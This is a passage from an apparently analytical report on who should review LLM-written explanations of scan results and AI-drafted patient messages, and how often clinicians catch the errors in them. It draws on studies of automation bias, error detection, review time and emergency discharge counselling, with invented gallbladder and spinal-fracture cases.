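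Finally, surgeons are hard to reach because they may be operating or at another hospital. They also have to learn the case from scratch before they can approve anything beyond the general facts. Their time is best spent checking the sentences about treatment, recovery, and warning signs specific to the injury.

### The emergency physician

The emergency physician has examined the patient, so he can catch an explanation that describes the scan correctly but doesn't fit the person. If her legs are weak, he will know that "this type of fracture is usually stable" is the wrong message. He also normally ordered the scan and has to read the result anyway, so reviewing the explanation adds less work for him than for a colleague new to the case.

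Emergency physicians are less able to judge a subtle MRI finding or predict how a fracture will look in three months. Most don't see their patients again after discharge, so they get little feedback on such predictions.

Of the 99 emergency physicians in the French survey, 20% said they read the entire report, compared with 30% of all non-surgical physicians. They were also more likely to copy the radiologist's conclusion unchanged into the patient's record (89% against 60%). If the radiologist mentioned an adrenal nodule only in the body of the report and the AI explanation omits it, a physician who has read only the conclusion won't notice the omission.

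Kassab and colleagues also found that emergency physicians were more likely than others to treat a preliminary report as final. A trainee writes the preliminary report, and a senior radiologist checks it later. If the senior radiologist changes the report, an explanation the emergency physician has already approved may now be wrong. The hospital then needs a way to withdraw the explanation and tell the patient.

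### The primary care provider

The primary care provider may know that a patient had cancer ten years ago at another hospital, or that an earlier scan showed the same nodule. He often knows what worries her and whether she tends to ignore instructions. He will probably also arrange follow-up for an incidental finding, so he is the right person to check any sentence that promises follow-up. General practitioners in the French survey were more likely than other non-surgical physicians to read the detailed findings along with the conclusion (47% against 34%), a useful habit in a reviewer.

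A general practitioner usually can't check the images and may not understand every technical term in the report. *Australian General Practitioners' Use of Diagnostic Lumbar Spine Imaging* (Rozbroj, Reed and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 general practitioners in Victoria, recruited in 2019. A few admitted to difficulty with the terms in some reports, particularly MRI reports. A reviewer who isn't sure what a term means can't tell whether the model has translated it correctly.

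The interviews were about scans for low back pain and predate current AI tools, but the researchers also asked about reports in plain language. Most of the doctors opposed them. They saw a report as a message between professionals, which the GP should then explain to the patient. One worried that a patient who read that everything was fine would not come back, even though someone can be ill and have a normal scan. Proofreading wouldn't resolve this objection, because it applies to accurate explanations as well as faulty ones.

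The doctors were more open to giving patients a separate text or adding a plain-language conclusion to the technical report. Physicians drew a similar distinction in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026), where 20 of them made 200 evaluations of AI-written explanations. They preferred the radiologist's own report in 74% of evaluations, but thought the AI version was better suited to patients in 81%.

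Rozbroj and colleagues found it unclear why a readable report would stop a GP from explaining it, especially as most of these GPs already gave patients the technical report. They conjectured that some GPs didn't want to lose more control over their patients' care. Several GPs also disliked radiologists recommending tests or treatment. One said he didn't need a radiologist's opinion on the cause of a patient's pain because "I've got the patient in front of me." Eleven of the 12 GPs were men, and the group's average age was 59, so younger GPs may think differently.

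The larger problem in an emergency is that the primary care provider's office is usually closed at night, and he may not hear about the visit for days. He can check the follow-up advice for the next month, but the hospital can't make the patient wait for him before explaining what to do that night.

### Nurses and physician assistants

Nurses often find out what a patient has misunderstood. When a nurse asks a patient to describe the plan in her own words, the patient may say she will rest until the brace arrives, although nobody has ordered one. The nurse also knows practical details, such as whether the patient can read the text without her glasses and who will help her to the bathroom. This makes nurses well placed to catch unclear wording, missing instructions and advice the patient can't follow.

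Nurses usually have no training in reading scans and don't choose the treatment. They can compare "no bone fragment in the spinal canal" with the explanation, but they may not know why the absence of a fragment matters.

A reviewer's knowledge of the case matters more than his or her job title. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant who ordered the scan has examined the patient and must act on the result, and so can check much of what an emergency physician could.

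Sing and colleagues suggest that nurses, physician assistants and emergency clinicians might use GPT-4o's explanations to understand MRI reports and counsel patients more confidently. This could be useful, but a clinician who needs the explanation to understand a report can't independently check whether the explanation is right.

Little direct evidence exists about nurses as reviewers. The clinicians in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined included 80 radiologists, 28 other physicians and 11 orthopaedic surgeons, with no separate count of nurses. The case for involving nurses is based on what they hear from patients, and nobody seems to have measured which errors they catch. A nurse's hour costs less than a surgeon's, but a busy emergency department may have no spare nursing time either.

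### Why similar ratings don't show equal skill

The meta-analysis is weak evidence that the choice of reviewer hardly matters, because its average ratings for radiologists and other clinicians come from different studies of different explanations. Radiologists gave AI explanations an average of 4.51 out of 5 for accuracy, across 1,798 reports in 17 studies, and other clinicians gave them 4.41, across 9,599 reports in nine studies. The difference could easily be due to chance.

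Even if both groups had rated the same texts, similar averages could hide a large difference in the errors they noticed. Suppose that five of 100 explanations contain a serious mistake. One reviewer finds all five, gives them 3 out of 5 and gives every other text full marks, averaging 4.90. Another notices none of the mistakes and gives all 100 texts full marks, averaging 5.00. The gap is only 0.10, the same as in the meta-analysis. To compare the professions' skill, researchers would have to plant known errors in the explanations and count how many each profession finds.

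A few studies have asked people from different professions to judge the same texts. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) gave 125 MRI reports on the lower spine to a radiologist, two trainee radiologists, a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon. Radiologists had written 104 of the reports and GPT-4o had written 21, all of them for doctors rather than patients. The five readers had to say which were which without seeing the images.

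| Reader | AI reports recognised (of 21) | Human reports wrongly called AI (of 104) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 14 | 8 | 88.0% |
| Trainee radiologist 1 | 3 | 25 | 65.6% |
| Trainee radiologist 2 | 14 | 0 | 94.4% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 19 | 25 | 78.4% |
| General practitioner | 17 | 39 | 65.6% |

The two trainees differed from each other far more than the radiologist differed from the surgeon. Someone who called every report human-written would have scored 83.2%, better than three of the five readers. The test measured whether readers could recognise an AI's style rather than find its mistakes, and the researchers had already checked the AI reports and found no false statements. Still, the results suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume that every member of a given profession will read carefully.

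In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (2026), a sports scientist and a geriatrician scored the same explanations on a scale from 4 to 20. The sports scientist gave the AI versions an average of 17.9 and the human-written versions 16.8. The geriatrician gave the AI versions 13.9 and the human-written versions 14.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two raters may have scored differently because of their training or their personal standards, but one rater from each profession is too few to tell which.

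*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (2026) used a larger panel, in which 15 experts each rated the same ten explanations. Of their ratings, 87.3% were "clinically safe". Pairs of experts agreed about safety 78.1% of the time. The researchers describe this as substantial agreement, but pairs would have agreed 77.8% of the time if the experts had assigned the same share of "unsafe" ratings at random. The experts therefore flagged the same explanations as unsafe hardly more often than chance would predict. A second reviewer may catch something the first missed, but may also object to something harmless.

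### One report, sentence by sentence

In this invented example, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with pain under his right ribs. A CT scan of his abdomen shows an inflamed gallbladder with a stone in its neck. The scan also includes the lowest part of his lungs, where the radiologist sees a 7 mm nodule. She reports both findings and notes that she has no earlier scan for comparison. The hospital's LLM then writes the eight sentences shown here.

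| Sentence in the explanation | What a reviewer needs to know | Who can best verify it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your gallbladder is inflamed, and a stone is blocking its outlet." | What the images show | Radiologist |
| "This is the cause of your pain." | The examination and blood tests | Emergency physician |
| "You will probably have an operation to remove it in the next few days." | Whether he is fit for surgery, and what the surgeon plans | Surgeon |
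| "Until then, you can eat and drink normally." | When the operation is, and whether he must fast | Surgeon, or the nurse carrying out the orders |
| "The scan also shows a spot about 7 mm wide in your right lung." | What the images show | Radiologist |
| "Spots like this are usually harmless." | Whether he smokes, has had cancer or has an older scan | Primary care provider |
| "Your family doctor will arrange another scan in a year." | Whether the doctor knows about it and agrees | Primary care provider |
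| "Come back at once if you get a fever or your skin turns yellow." | Whether he is going home, and what could go wrong | Emergency physician |

A reviewer who has only the source report can confirm that the explanation describes the gallbladder and the nodule as the radiologist did. The other six sentences depend on information outside the report, and two of them could do real harm. If the man is due for surgery that morning, telling him to eat normally could delay the operation or make the anaesthetic more dangerous. A nurse who knows about the fasting order would probably catch this error within seconds.

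The sentence about harmless spots is a harder case. Suppose another hospital treated the man for bowel cancer four years ago. Most small lung nodules are harmless, but in him one could mean that the cancer has spread, so waiting a year might be a serious mistake. The radiologist may have received only the words "abdominal pain", and the emergency physician may not have asked about old illnesses while treating an urgent one. The primary care provider would recognise the problem at once, but he is asleep and won't see the text until the patient has had it for days.

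The hospital could avoid some of these risks by having the model explain only the gallbladder and nodule findings. A radiologist could then approve the whole explanation, but someone would have to tell the man in person what happens next, which is what he most wants to know.

### One approver, several, or a default

Published proposals differ on who should approve the explanations. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the reporting radiologist or a "governance lead" approve AI summaries on a patient portal. A governance lead who hasn't seen the images and doesn't know the patient can check little in an individual summary. Sing and colleagues want both the radiologist and the surgeon to proofread. Alabed and colleagues think radiologists should check technical accuracy while the referring doctor puts the result in context, but say it remains unclear who is responsible for release. None of the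 38 studies they reviewed tested any such arrangement in everyday care.

With a single approver, everyone knows who has to act, and the patient waits for only one person. However, that person is likely to miss errors outside their specialty. A radiologist would probably approve "you can eat and drink normally", and a surgeon might pay little attention to the lung nodule. A hospital can accept this risk for short explanations within the approver's knowledge, but relying on one person becomes less safe as an explanation covers more.

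Splitting the approval between several clinicians can catch some errors that one clinician would miss, but it takes longer. If three clinicians must approve a text, and each has an independent 80% chance of replying within four hours, the chance that all three do so is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each may also assume that a colleague has checked a doubtful sentence. The hospital can reduce that risk by assigning specific sentences to each clinician, so that the surgeon, for example, approves the treatment plan instead of glancing over the whole text. If the surgeon then changes the plan, someone has to check that the discharge advice still fits.

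A third option is to name a default approver, who handles every explanation and asks for help when a sentence goes beyond what he knows. In an emergency department, the ordering clinician would be the natural choice, since he has seen the patient and must act on the result. He needs the authority to delete a sentence if nobody can verify it in time, and a named replacement for when his shift ends. The patient then has one person clearly in charge of the text, and the surgeon reviews only the sentences that need surgical expertise.

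This arrangement fails when the default approver doesn't realise that he needs help. The emergency physician in the gallbladder example would have no reason to question "usually harmless" if he hadn't heard about the bowel cancer. The hospital could address this with fixed rules, such as sending every incidental finding to the primary care provider and withholding any reassurance about it until he replies. Such rules would sometimes delay harmless information, but they wouldn't depend on a tired physician recognising what he doesn't know.

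The emergency physician could approve the description of the woman's fractured vertebra that evening and add the symptoms that should bring her back. He would phone the surgeon about the brace and lifting, and delete the sentences about them if he couldn't reach the surgeon. The explanation would still mention the adrenal nodule, without calling it harmless, and the woman's primary care provider would receive a request to follow it up.

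## How well clinicians catch errors when they review

A reviewer who knows enough to recognise a mistake may still miss it. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from clinicians editing LLM-drafted replies to patients' portal messages before sending them. Reviewing an explanation is similar, though a rewritten report is probably easier to check because the reviewer can compare it with a single source. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

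### From opening the draft to sending it

Suppose the emergency physician has to review the explanation for the woman with the fractured vertebra. He opens it between two other patients. If he reads it before the radiologist's report, he learns about the scan from the model, and he may not notice later that the model left something out. Reading the report first avoids this but takes longer.

The clinician should then compare the explanation with the test report and the rest of the patient's record. This step is easy to skip because a fluent text seems complete. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives the example of an intern who reads only an LLM's summary of the night's events before morning rounds. The intern could miss a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level that appears in the nursing notes.

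Some reviewers don't have the patient's record. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) had two physicians assess 201 GPT-3.5 drafts next to the patients' messages, without notes or laboratory results. The physicians had no more information about each patient than the model was given, so they had to assume that the medication lists and appointments the model used were correct.

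Next, the reviewer has to judge whether the text is right for this patient. A draft can make that harder by giving advice when the clinician should first ask the patient for more information. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while getting used to the drug. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

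The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such cases are common. It estimated that 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from three small models that had received no special training or guidance. A physician busy improving an answer may not realise that he should have asked a question first. In the case of the fractured vertebra, he might edit a sentence about painkillers without asking whether the woman can pass urine.

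Editing can also fail, because it is easier to fix a draft's wording than to replace its plan. Once physicians send the text, they will rarely find out that they missed something, because patients don't know the text is wrong and may go to a different hospital if they come to harm.

### Why edited drafts stay close to the original

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers studied it long before LLMs existed. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* cites an experiment by Lyell and colleagues with a decision-support system, software that advises clinicians. The task was evidently hard even with good advice, since the error rate was 58.8% when the system was accurate, but it rose to 86.6% when the system was inaccurate.

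Anchoring is a related tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, found signs of both habits in a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 invented messages from cancer patients. An oncologist corrected them, and GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

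The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited drafts. GPT-4's drafts included instructions to come in for an examination, or the doctor's next steps, less often than the physicians' replies did. They more often included explanations of the condition and recommendations for things patients could do for themselves. The six physicians who edited the drafts left the topics and this balance much the same, although they had written quite differently on their own.

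The drafts also made the physicians agree more with each other. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.10 for the content of the replies they wrote themselves and 0.52 for the drafts they edited. Patients may benefit if their advice depends less on which doctor answers. However, two physicians who accept the same wrong draft will also agree. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians sometimes adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

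The physicians judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. These percentages don't show how many dangers remained after editing, and newer models have since replaced the 2023 version of GPT-4. The physicians' tendency to keep the draft's content may well persist after these particular mistakes disappear.

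### A simulation with four dangerous drafts

The most direct test of reviewers is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the simulation included 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, and each error had to be caught in a different way.

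| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a drug | Close reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition that the symptoms could mean a blood clot | A fresh look at the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, dismissed as a stomach bug | A fresh look at the message, and suspicion of a less common illness |

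According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. On average, each physician missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all of them. Five of the 20 noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis.

Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those cases as successes.

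Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% (15 physicians) thought the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had sent a message containing a serious mistake. Physicians' confidence in a tool is therefore poor evidence that they are catching its errors.

Biro and colleagues suggest several explanations besides automation bias. A physician may assume that the draft matches what he already thinks (confirmation bias). He may also stop looking for other diagnoses once the draft has offered a plausible one. For example, a stomach bug would explain a child's vomiting, so nothing in the draft would seem wrong. Tiredness and heavy workloads probably make these problems worse.

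The simulation was small and the patients were fictitious. Physicians might be more careful with patients they know, or less careful in a clinic where they are often interrupted. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study didn't test how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing a reply themselves. Because the researchers chose which drafts to include, the results can't be used to estimate how often an LLM makes such errors.

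### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Biro and colleagues think the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. Yet four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a far higher share than a reviewer is likely to meet in ordinary work. At a rate of nine clinically significant errors per 1,000 explanations, a physician who reviews 40 a day would see one about every three days. The rest of the time, the physician reads carefully without finding anything serious, and approving a text quickly does no visible harm.

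Reading faster is a natural response to that experience, but it becomes dangerous because physicians get so little feedback. A physician who misses the error on the third day has another uneventful week and more reason to trust the tool. The simulation can't show how strong this effect is, since all 20 physicians saw the same proportion of faulty drafts.

Better models could therefore make reviewers less careful. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used record system, with drafts from a hospital's own tools. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while the hospital's averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the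 hospital's drafts to need much less editing effort. Cao and colleagues caution that they did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

### How many errors survive review

The residual rate is the rate of errors that remain after review:

Residual rate = error rate × share of errors missed

The pooled rate of clinically significant errors in rewritten radiology reports was 0.9%, or nine per 1,000. If reviewers miss 65% of these errors, as they did with the easier drafts in the simulation, they would catch about three per 1,000 explanations, and about six would reach patients (9 × 0.65 = 5.9). If they miss 75%, they would catch about two, and about seven would reach patients (9 × 0.75 = 6.8).

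This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines studies of different tasks. The error rate comes from GPT-3.5 rewriting radiology reports, and the share of errors missed comes from primary care physicians editing replies to messages. A radiologist comparing an explanation with her own report might miss far fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss every kind of error, and it leaves out any errors they add.

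The error rate before review has the largest effect on how many errors reach patients. Radiologists in the trial of simplified cancer reports found severe errors in 4% to 8% of the texts. If reviewers missed the same shares of these errors, between 26 and 60 severe errors per 1,000 texts would reach patients. So a hospital can't estimate the error rate after review without measuring how often its own tool makes mistakes on its own reports.

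The formula also helps show when a better model is worth having even if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose a new model makes five significant errors per 1,000 instead of nine. Even if reviewers stopped checking altogether, five would reach patients, fewer than the six or seven that get through with the older model. A smaller improvement, from nine errors to eight, would be lost if the share of errors that reviewers missed rose from 65% to 75%.

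### What review costs

If a review takes two minutes, checking 1,000 explanations takes about 33 hours. If those explanations contain nine significant errors and reviewers miss 65% to 75% of them, a hospital would need 11 to 15 hours of clinicians' time to catch each error. At the error rates in the cancer trial, it would need one to three hours. Review therefore catches far more errors per hour in long, complicated reports than in simple ones.

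A New York University (NYU) study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), analysed software logs of 75 healthcare professionals' daily work between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals chose to start with the AI's draft in 19.4% of cases. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, in a study of more than 55,000 messages. The professionals decided when to use a draft, so they may have picked easier messages.

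If each draft that clinicians used saved 24 seconds, the 19 or so used out of every 100 would save just under eight minutes in total. Spending more than about six seconds looking at each of the other 81 would cancel that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, so 20 seconds of reading would become 47. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

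Other hospitals have found similarly small savings. At UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians spent longer reading messages with GPT-4 drafts, took as long to reply and sent longer replies. At a non-English-speaking hospital, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians wrote faster when they used the draft, but extra reading time cancelled out the gain. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. This may be because the drafts were good or because the clinicians anchored on them, and the percentage can't show which.

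Reviewing AI drafts can change how demanding clinicians find their work, as well as how long it takes. At Stanford, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. By contrast, in the Ohio State University pilot that led to Lee and colleagues' study, two of six volunteer physicians dropped out early. The other four all voted against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing and editing its drafts made their work more mentally demanding.

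Reading time should rise if clinicians are checking the drafts properly. A hospital that buys an LLM to save clinicians' time and also relies on them to catch its errors therefore has two goals that are in tension. When the time saved is large, someone should check whether clinicians are still comparing the drafts with the record.

The Dartmouth study is the largest attempt to estimate how much editing drafts need. Seegmiller and colleagues collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, but used nearly all of them to train models. They tested the models on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. Another LLM acted as judge and compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision was the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall was the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The study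 combined them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described eight themes clinicians usually cover. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have to delete about 80% of the draft and still write 57% of the reply. The published F1 score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall gives 0.27, presumably because the researchers averaged the scores differently.

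Another clinician's reply did no better as a draft than the model's, scoring 0.24, so much of the editing evidently reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the LLM. Dartmouth says that physicians may spend longer correcting a draft than writing a reply. This is plausible, but nobody timed the editing, and no clinician used the models to answer live messages. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only if physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

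### Ways to help reviewers

Shorter drafts leave less to check, and clinicians in the NYU study used them more often, but the researchers didn't count how many errors the clinicians found. A short draft can still be wrong about an emergency, and clinicians might even check it less carefully if it seems simple.

Seegmiller and colleagues suggest giving clinicians "nudges" about what to cover instead of a finished text. For the nauseated patient, a nudge might tell the physician to ask about other symptoms. The physician would have to form an opinion before writing, which should reduce anchoring, but the researchers haven't tested this. They did test training small models on pairs of better and worse replies, which raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 29%, close to the clinicians' 36%. This leaves reviewers fewer omissions to catch but doesn't help them catch the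 ones that remain.

Linking each sentence of an explanation to the matching sentence in the source report would make comparison quicker. If the explanation included a made-up size for the woman's adrenal nodule, the reviewer would see that the sentence had no source. If it left the nodule out, there would be no sentence to link, so the software would also have to highlight the parts of the report that the explanation didn't use. Flagging sentences generated with low confidence could help too, though reviewers might then read the rest less carefully.

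Another option is to have a second model check for errors before the clinician reviews the text. GPT-4 did almost as well as senior radiologists at finding mistakes that researchers had inserted into radiology reports, and both found more than 80% of them. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught only about a third. Many of the mistakes in the radiology reports were dictation errors, which are easier to see than a missed diagnosis. The radiologists were also looking for errors, while Biro's physicians were mainly trying to answer messages. Hospitals could therefore ask reviewers to identify the riskiest sentence before they approve a text, and test whether that helps.

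In its summary of the simulation, epocrates recommends error-detection systems and training for clinicians. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the simulation didn't test either. The NYU and Dartmouth studies didn't compare how many errors reviewers caught with and without such measures, so they can't show that any of them raises detection.

A hospital could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by having the software occasionally insert a known mistake into an explanation. The software would record whether the reviewer caught the mistake and, if not, stop the text from reaching the patient. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share missed to within ten percentage points. Reviewers would also get feedback they normally lack and would encounter errors more often. The main danger is that a software fault could let a planted error reach a patient, so the hospital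 would need to test this safeguard thoroughly first.

### What review does catch

Even in Biro's simulation, physicians stopped between a quarter and a third of the serious errors, and without review all of them would have reached patients. Real clinicians also seem more selective than the simulation suggests. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one live deployment of GPT-4, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both percentages have the same base, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

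Many of the discarded drafts were poor, and patients would have received them without a reviewer. Lee and colleagues found only weaknesses in 27.4% of their GPT-3.5 drafts, only strengths in 26.4%, and some of each in the rest.

An expert and a model can also do better together than either does alone. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 13 retina specialists assessed answers to 21 questions like those patients ask. GPT-4 answers that an expert had edited scored higher for quality than answers from experts alone or from any of the chatbots. The experts also reported that editing took less time than writing. However, retina specialists are close to ideal reviewers for questions about the retina, and most hospitals can't have a specialist in the subject review every text.

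Clinician review should also be judged against what patients receive without AI. Nobody normally checks a physician's own messages before they go out. In Chen's experiment, those messages were short, varied widely between physicians and were less likely than GPT-4's to tell patients what to do if their condition got worse. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated replies by GPT-4 and by healthcare professionals as comparable in quality, although GPT-4's replies used more complex language. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-generated messages to patients on par with clinicians* reports that the AI was weaker on messages about laboratory results, which is a concern for hospitals that want to use LLMs to explain results.

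A rate of six or seven significant errors per 1,000 reviewed explanations may be higher or lower than the rate when clinicians write without AI. To find out, researchers would have to count errors the same way in messages that clinicians wrote themselves. For test results, the alternative to an AI-written explanation is often the source report alone, which patients can misread even when it contains no errors.

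*Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024) tested explanations of cancer reports and found that both patients and doctors were reluctant to trust ChatGPT's answers unless someone, preferably a clinician, had checked them. A note saying that a doctor has approved the explanation would therefore make many patients more willing to rely on it, but it could also make them less likely to question an error the doctor missed.

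## Counselling in the emergency department without the specialist

The emergency physician who approves an AI-written explanation may be the only doctor the patient talks to before she goes home. She often has no follow-up appointment where she could ask about her report, as an outpatient could, and the surgeon who would treat her may never have heard of her. If the physician misses a mistake in the explanation, other clinicians have fewer chances to notice it.

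### What is different about an emergency visit

At night, a trainee or an off-site radiologist often reads the scan first, and a senior radiologist may change the reading after the patient has left. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, warn that night shifts can increase fatigue and make diagnosis less accurate. They also suggest leaving incidental findings for a radiologist with more relevant experience to interpret later. This probably improves the readings, but it means an explanation written that evening describes an unfinished report.

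Sing and colleagues report that emergency departments often rely on spine surgeons to explain MRI results to patients, but the surgeons are often delayed or unavailable. The patient may be in pain or drowsy from strong painkillers. The emergency physician met her a few hours ago and may not know whether her left leg has always been weak.

Discharge conversations are also short, typically lasting just under three minutes in *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025). Observers followed 175 adults through two New York emergency departments in 2023 and 2024 and compared what staff said and wrote with a checklist based on national guidelines. Staff held 24% of the discharge conversations in a hallway. They told 87% of patients their diagnosis but only 54% which symptoms should bring them back. The discharge papers gave these warnings to 81%, so up to 19% of patients may have received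 no warning, spoken or written. Staff checked whether the patient had understood in 53% of discharges.

Patients who preferred a language other than English heard the warnings less often than English speakers (42% vs. 63%). The observers worked only from 8:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m., so the study doesn't cover nights, when there are usually fewer staff.

Patients also misunderstand much of what staff do tell them. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, asked 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return, but only if the doctor had discussed those subjects. Of the 239 patients who had a normal discharge, 49% did not fully understand at least one subject. Based on the published counts, doctors gave return warnings to about 143 of these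 patients, and 84 (35% of the 239) fully understood them. The share who knew when to return was probably higher, because nurses gave some patients these warnings while putting on a cast. However, the study excluded people who were confused, intoxicated or not fluent in Dutch.

For the next 244 patients, nurses added "teach-back", in which the patient repeats the plan in her own words and the nurse corrects any mistakes. The share with an incomplete understanding fell to 11.9%, and the extra conversation took an average of 99 seconds. The study wasn't randomised, fewer of the teach-back patients came at busy times, and those patients had just rehearsed the answers. Two to four days later the difference was smaller but still substantial (34% against 53%). A nurse could also use teach-back after giving a patient an AI-written explanation, to check whether the patient had understood it.

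### What adequate counselling must contain

*Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic, 2024) lists six essentials: the diagnosis, new medicines, care at home, how long the illness will last, reasons to return and follow-up. After a serious scan result, a patient also needs to know what is still uncertain and what her treatment options are. A scan report contains little of this information.

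| What the patient needs to know | Is it in the scan report? | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What the scan found | Yes | Radiologist |
| What is uncertain, and whether the reading is final | Partly | Radiologist |
| Whether the finding explains her symptoms | Rarely | Emergency physician |
| The treatment options and their risks | Rarely | Specialist |
| Which medicines to take, and which to stop | No | Emergency physician |
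| Whether she may walk, lift, drive or work | No | Specialist |
| How long recovery should take | No | Specialist |
| Who will follow up each finding, and when | Sometimes a suggested scan, but no appointment | Emergency physician and primary care provider |
| Which symptoms mean she must come back | Rarely | Emergency physician and specialist |

The reviewer has to supply what the report lacks, and for a serious injury the emergency physician may not know it either.

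### A burst fracture at eleven at night

In this invented example, a 45-year-old roofer falls from a ladder and is taken to a small hospital. A trainee's preliminary CT report describes a burst fracture of the first lumbar vertebra, with a small piece of bone pushed back towards the spinal canal and "possible injury to the posterior ligamentous complex". The nearest spine surgeon is operating in another city.

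A simple compression fracture crushes the front of a vertebra, while a burst fracture also breaks its back wall, next to the spinal canal. If the ligaments behind the vertebrae also tear, the spine may bend further and bone may press on the nerves. According to *Study Protocol for a Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial*, surgeons largely agree that patients with nerve damage or a torn ligament complex do better with an operation. It reports that no treatment recommendation exists for burst fractures with neither.

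Surgeons often use the Thoracolumbar Injury Classification and Severity Score (TLICS) to help them decide:

TLICS = points for fracture type + points for nerve injury + points for ligament injury

The scoring table in *Nonoperative Management in Intact Burst Fracture Patient* gives two points for a burst fracture and none for undamaged nerves. It adds nothing for intact ligaments, two points for a suspected ligament injury and three for a definite one. If the roofer's nerves are undamaged, he scores 2 with intact ligaments, 4 with a suspected injury and 5 with a definite one. *Percutaneous Treatment of Traumatic A3 Burst Fractures of the Thoracolumbar Junction* says that doctors have traditionally managed scores below 4 without surgery, and it places patients who score 4 in a "grey zone". At the Korean hospital in *Comparative Radiologic and Morphologic Analysis of Posterolateral Fusion and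 Percutaneous Pedicle Screw*, surgeons considered operating only when the score was 4 or higher.

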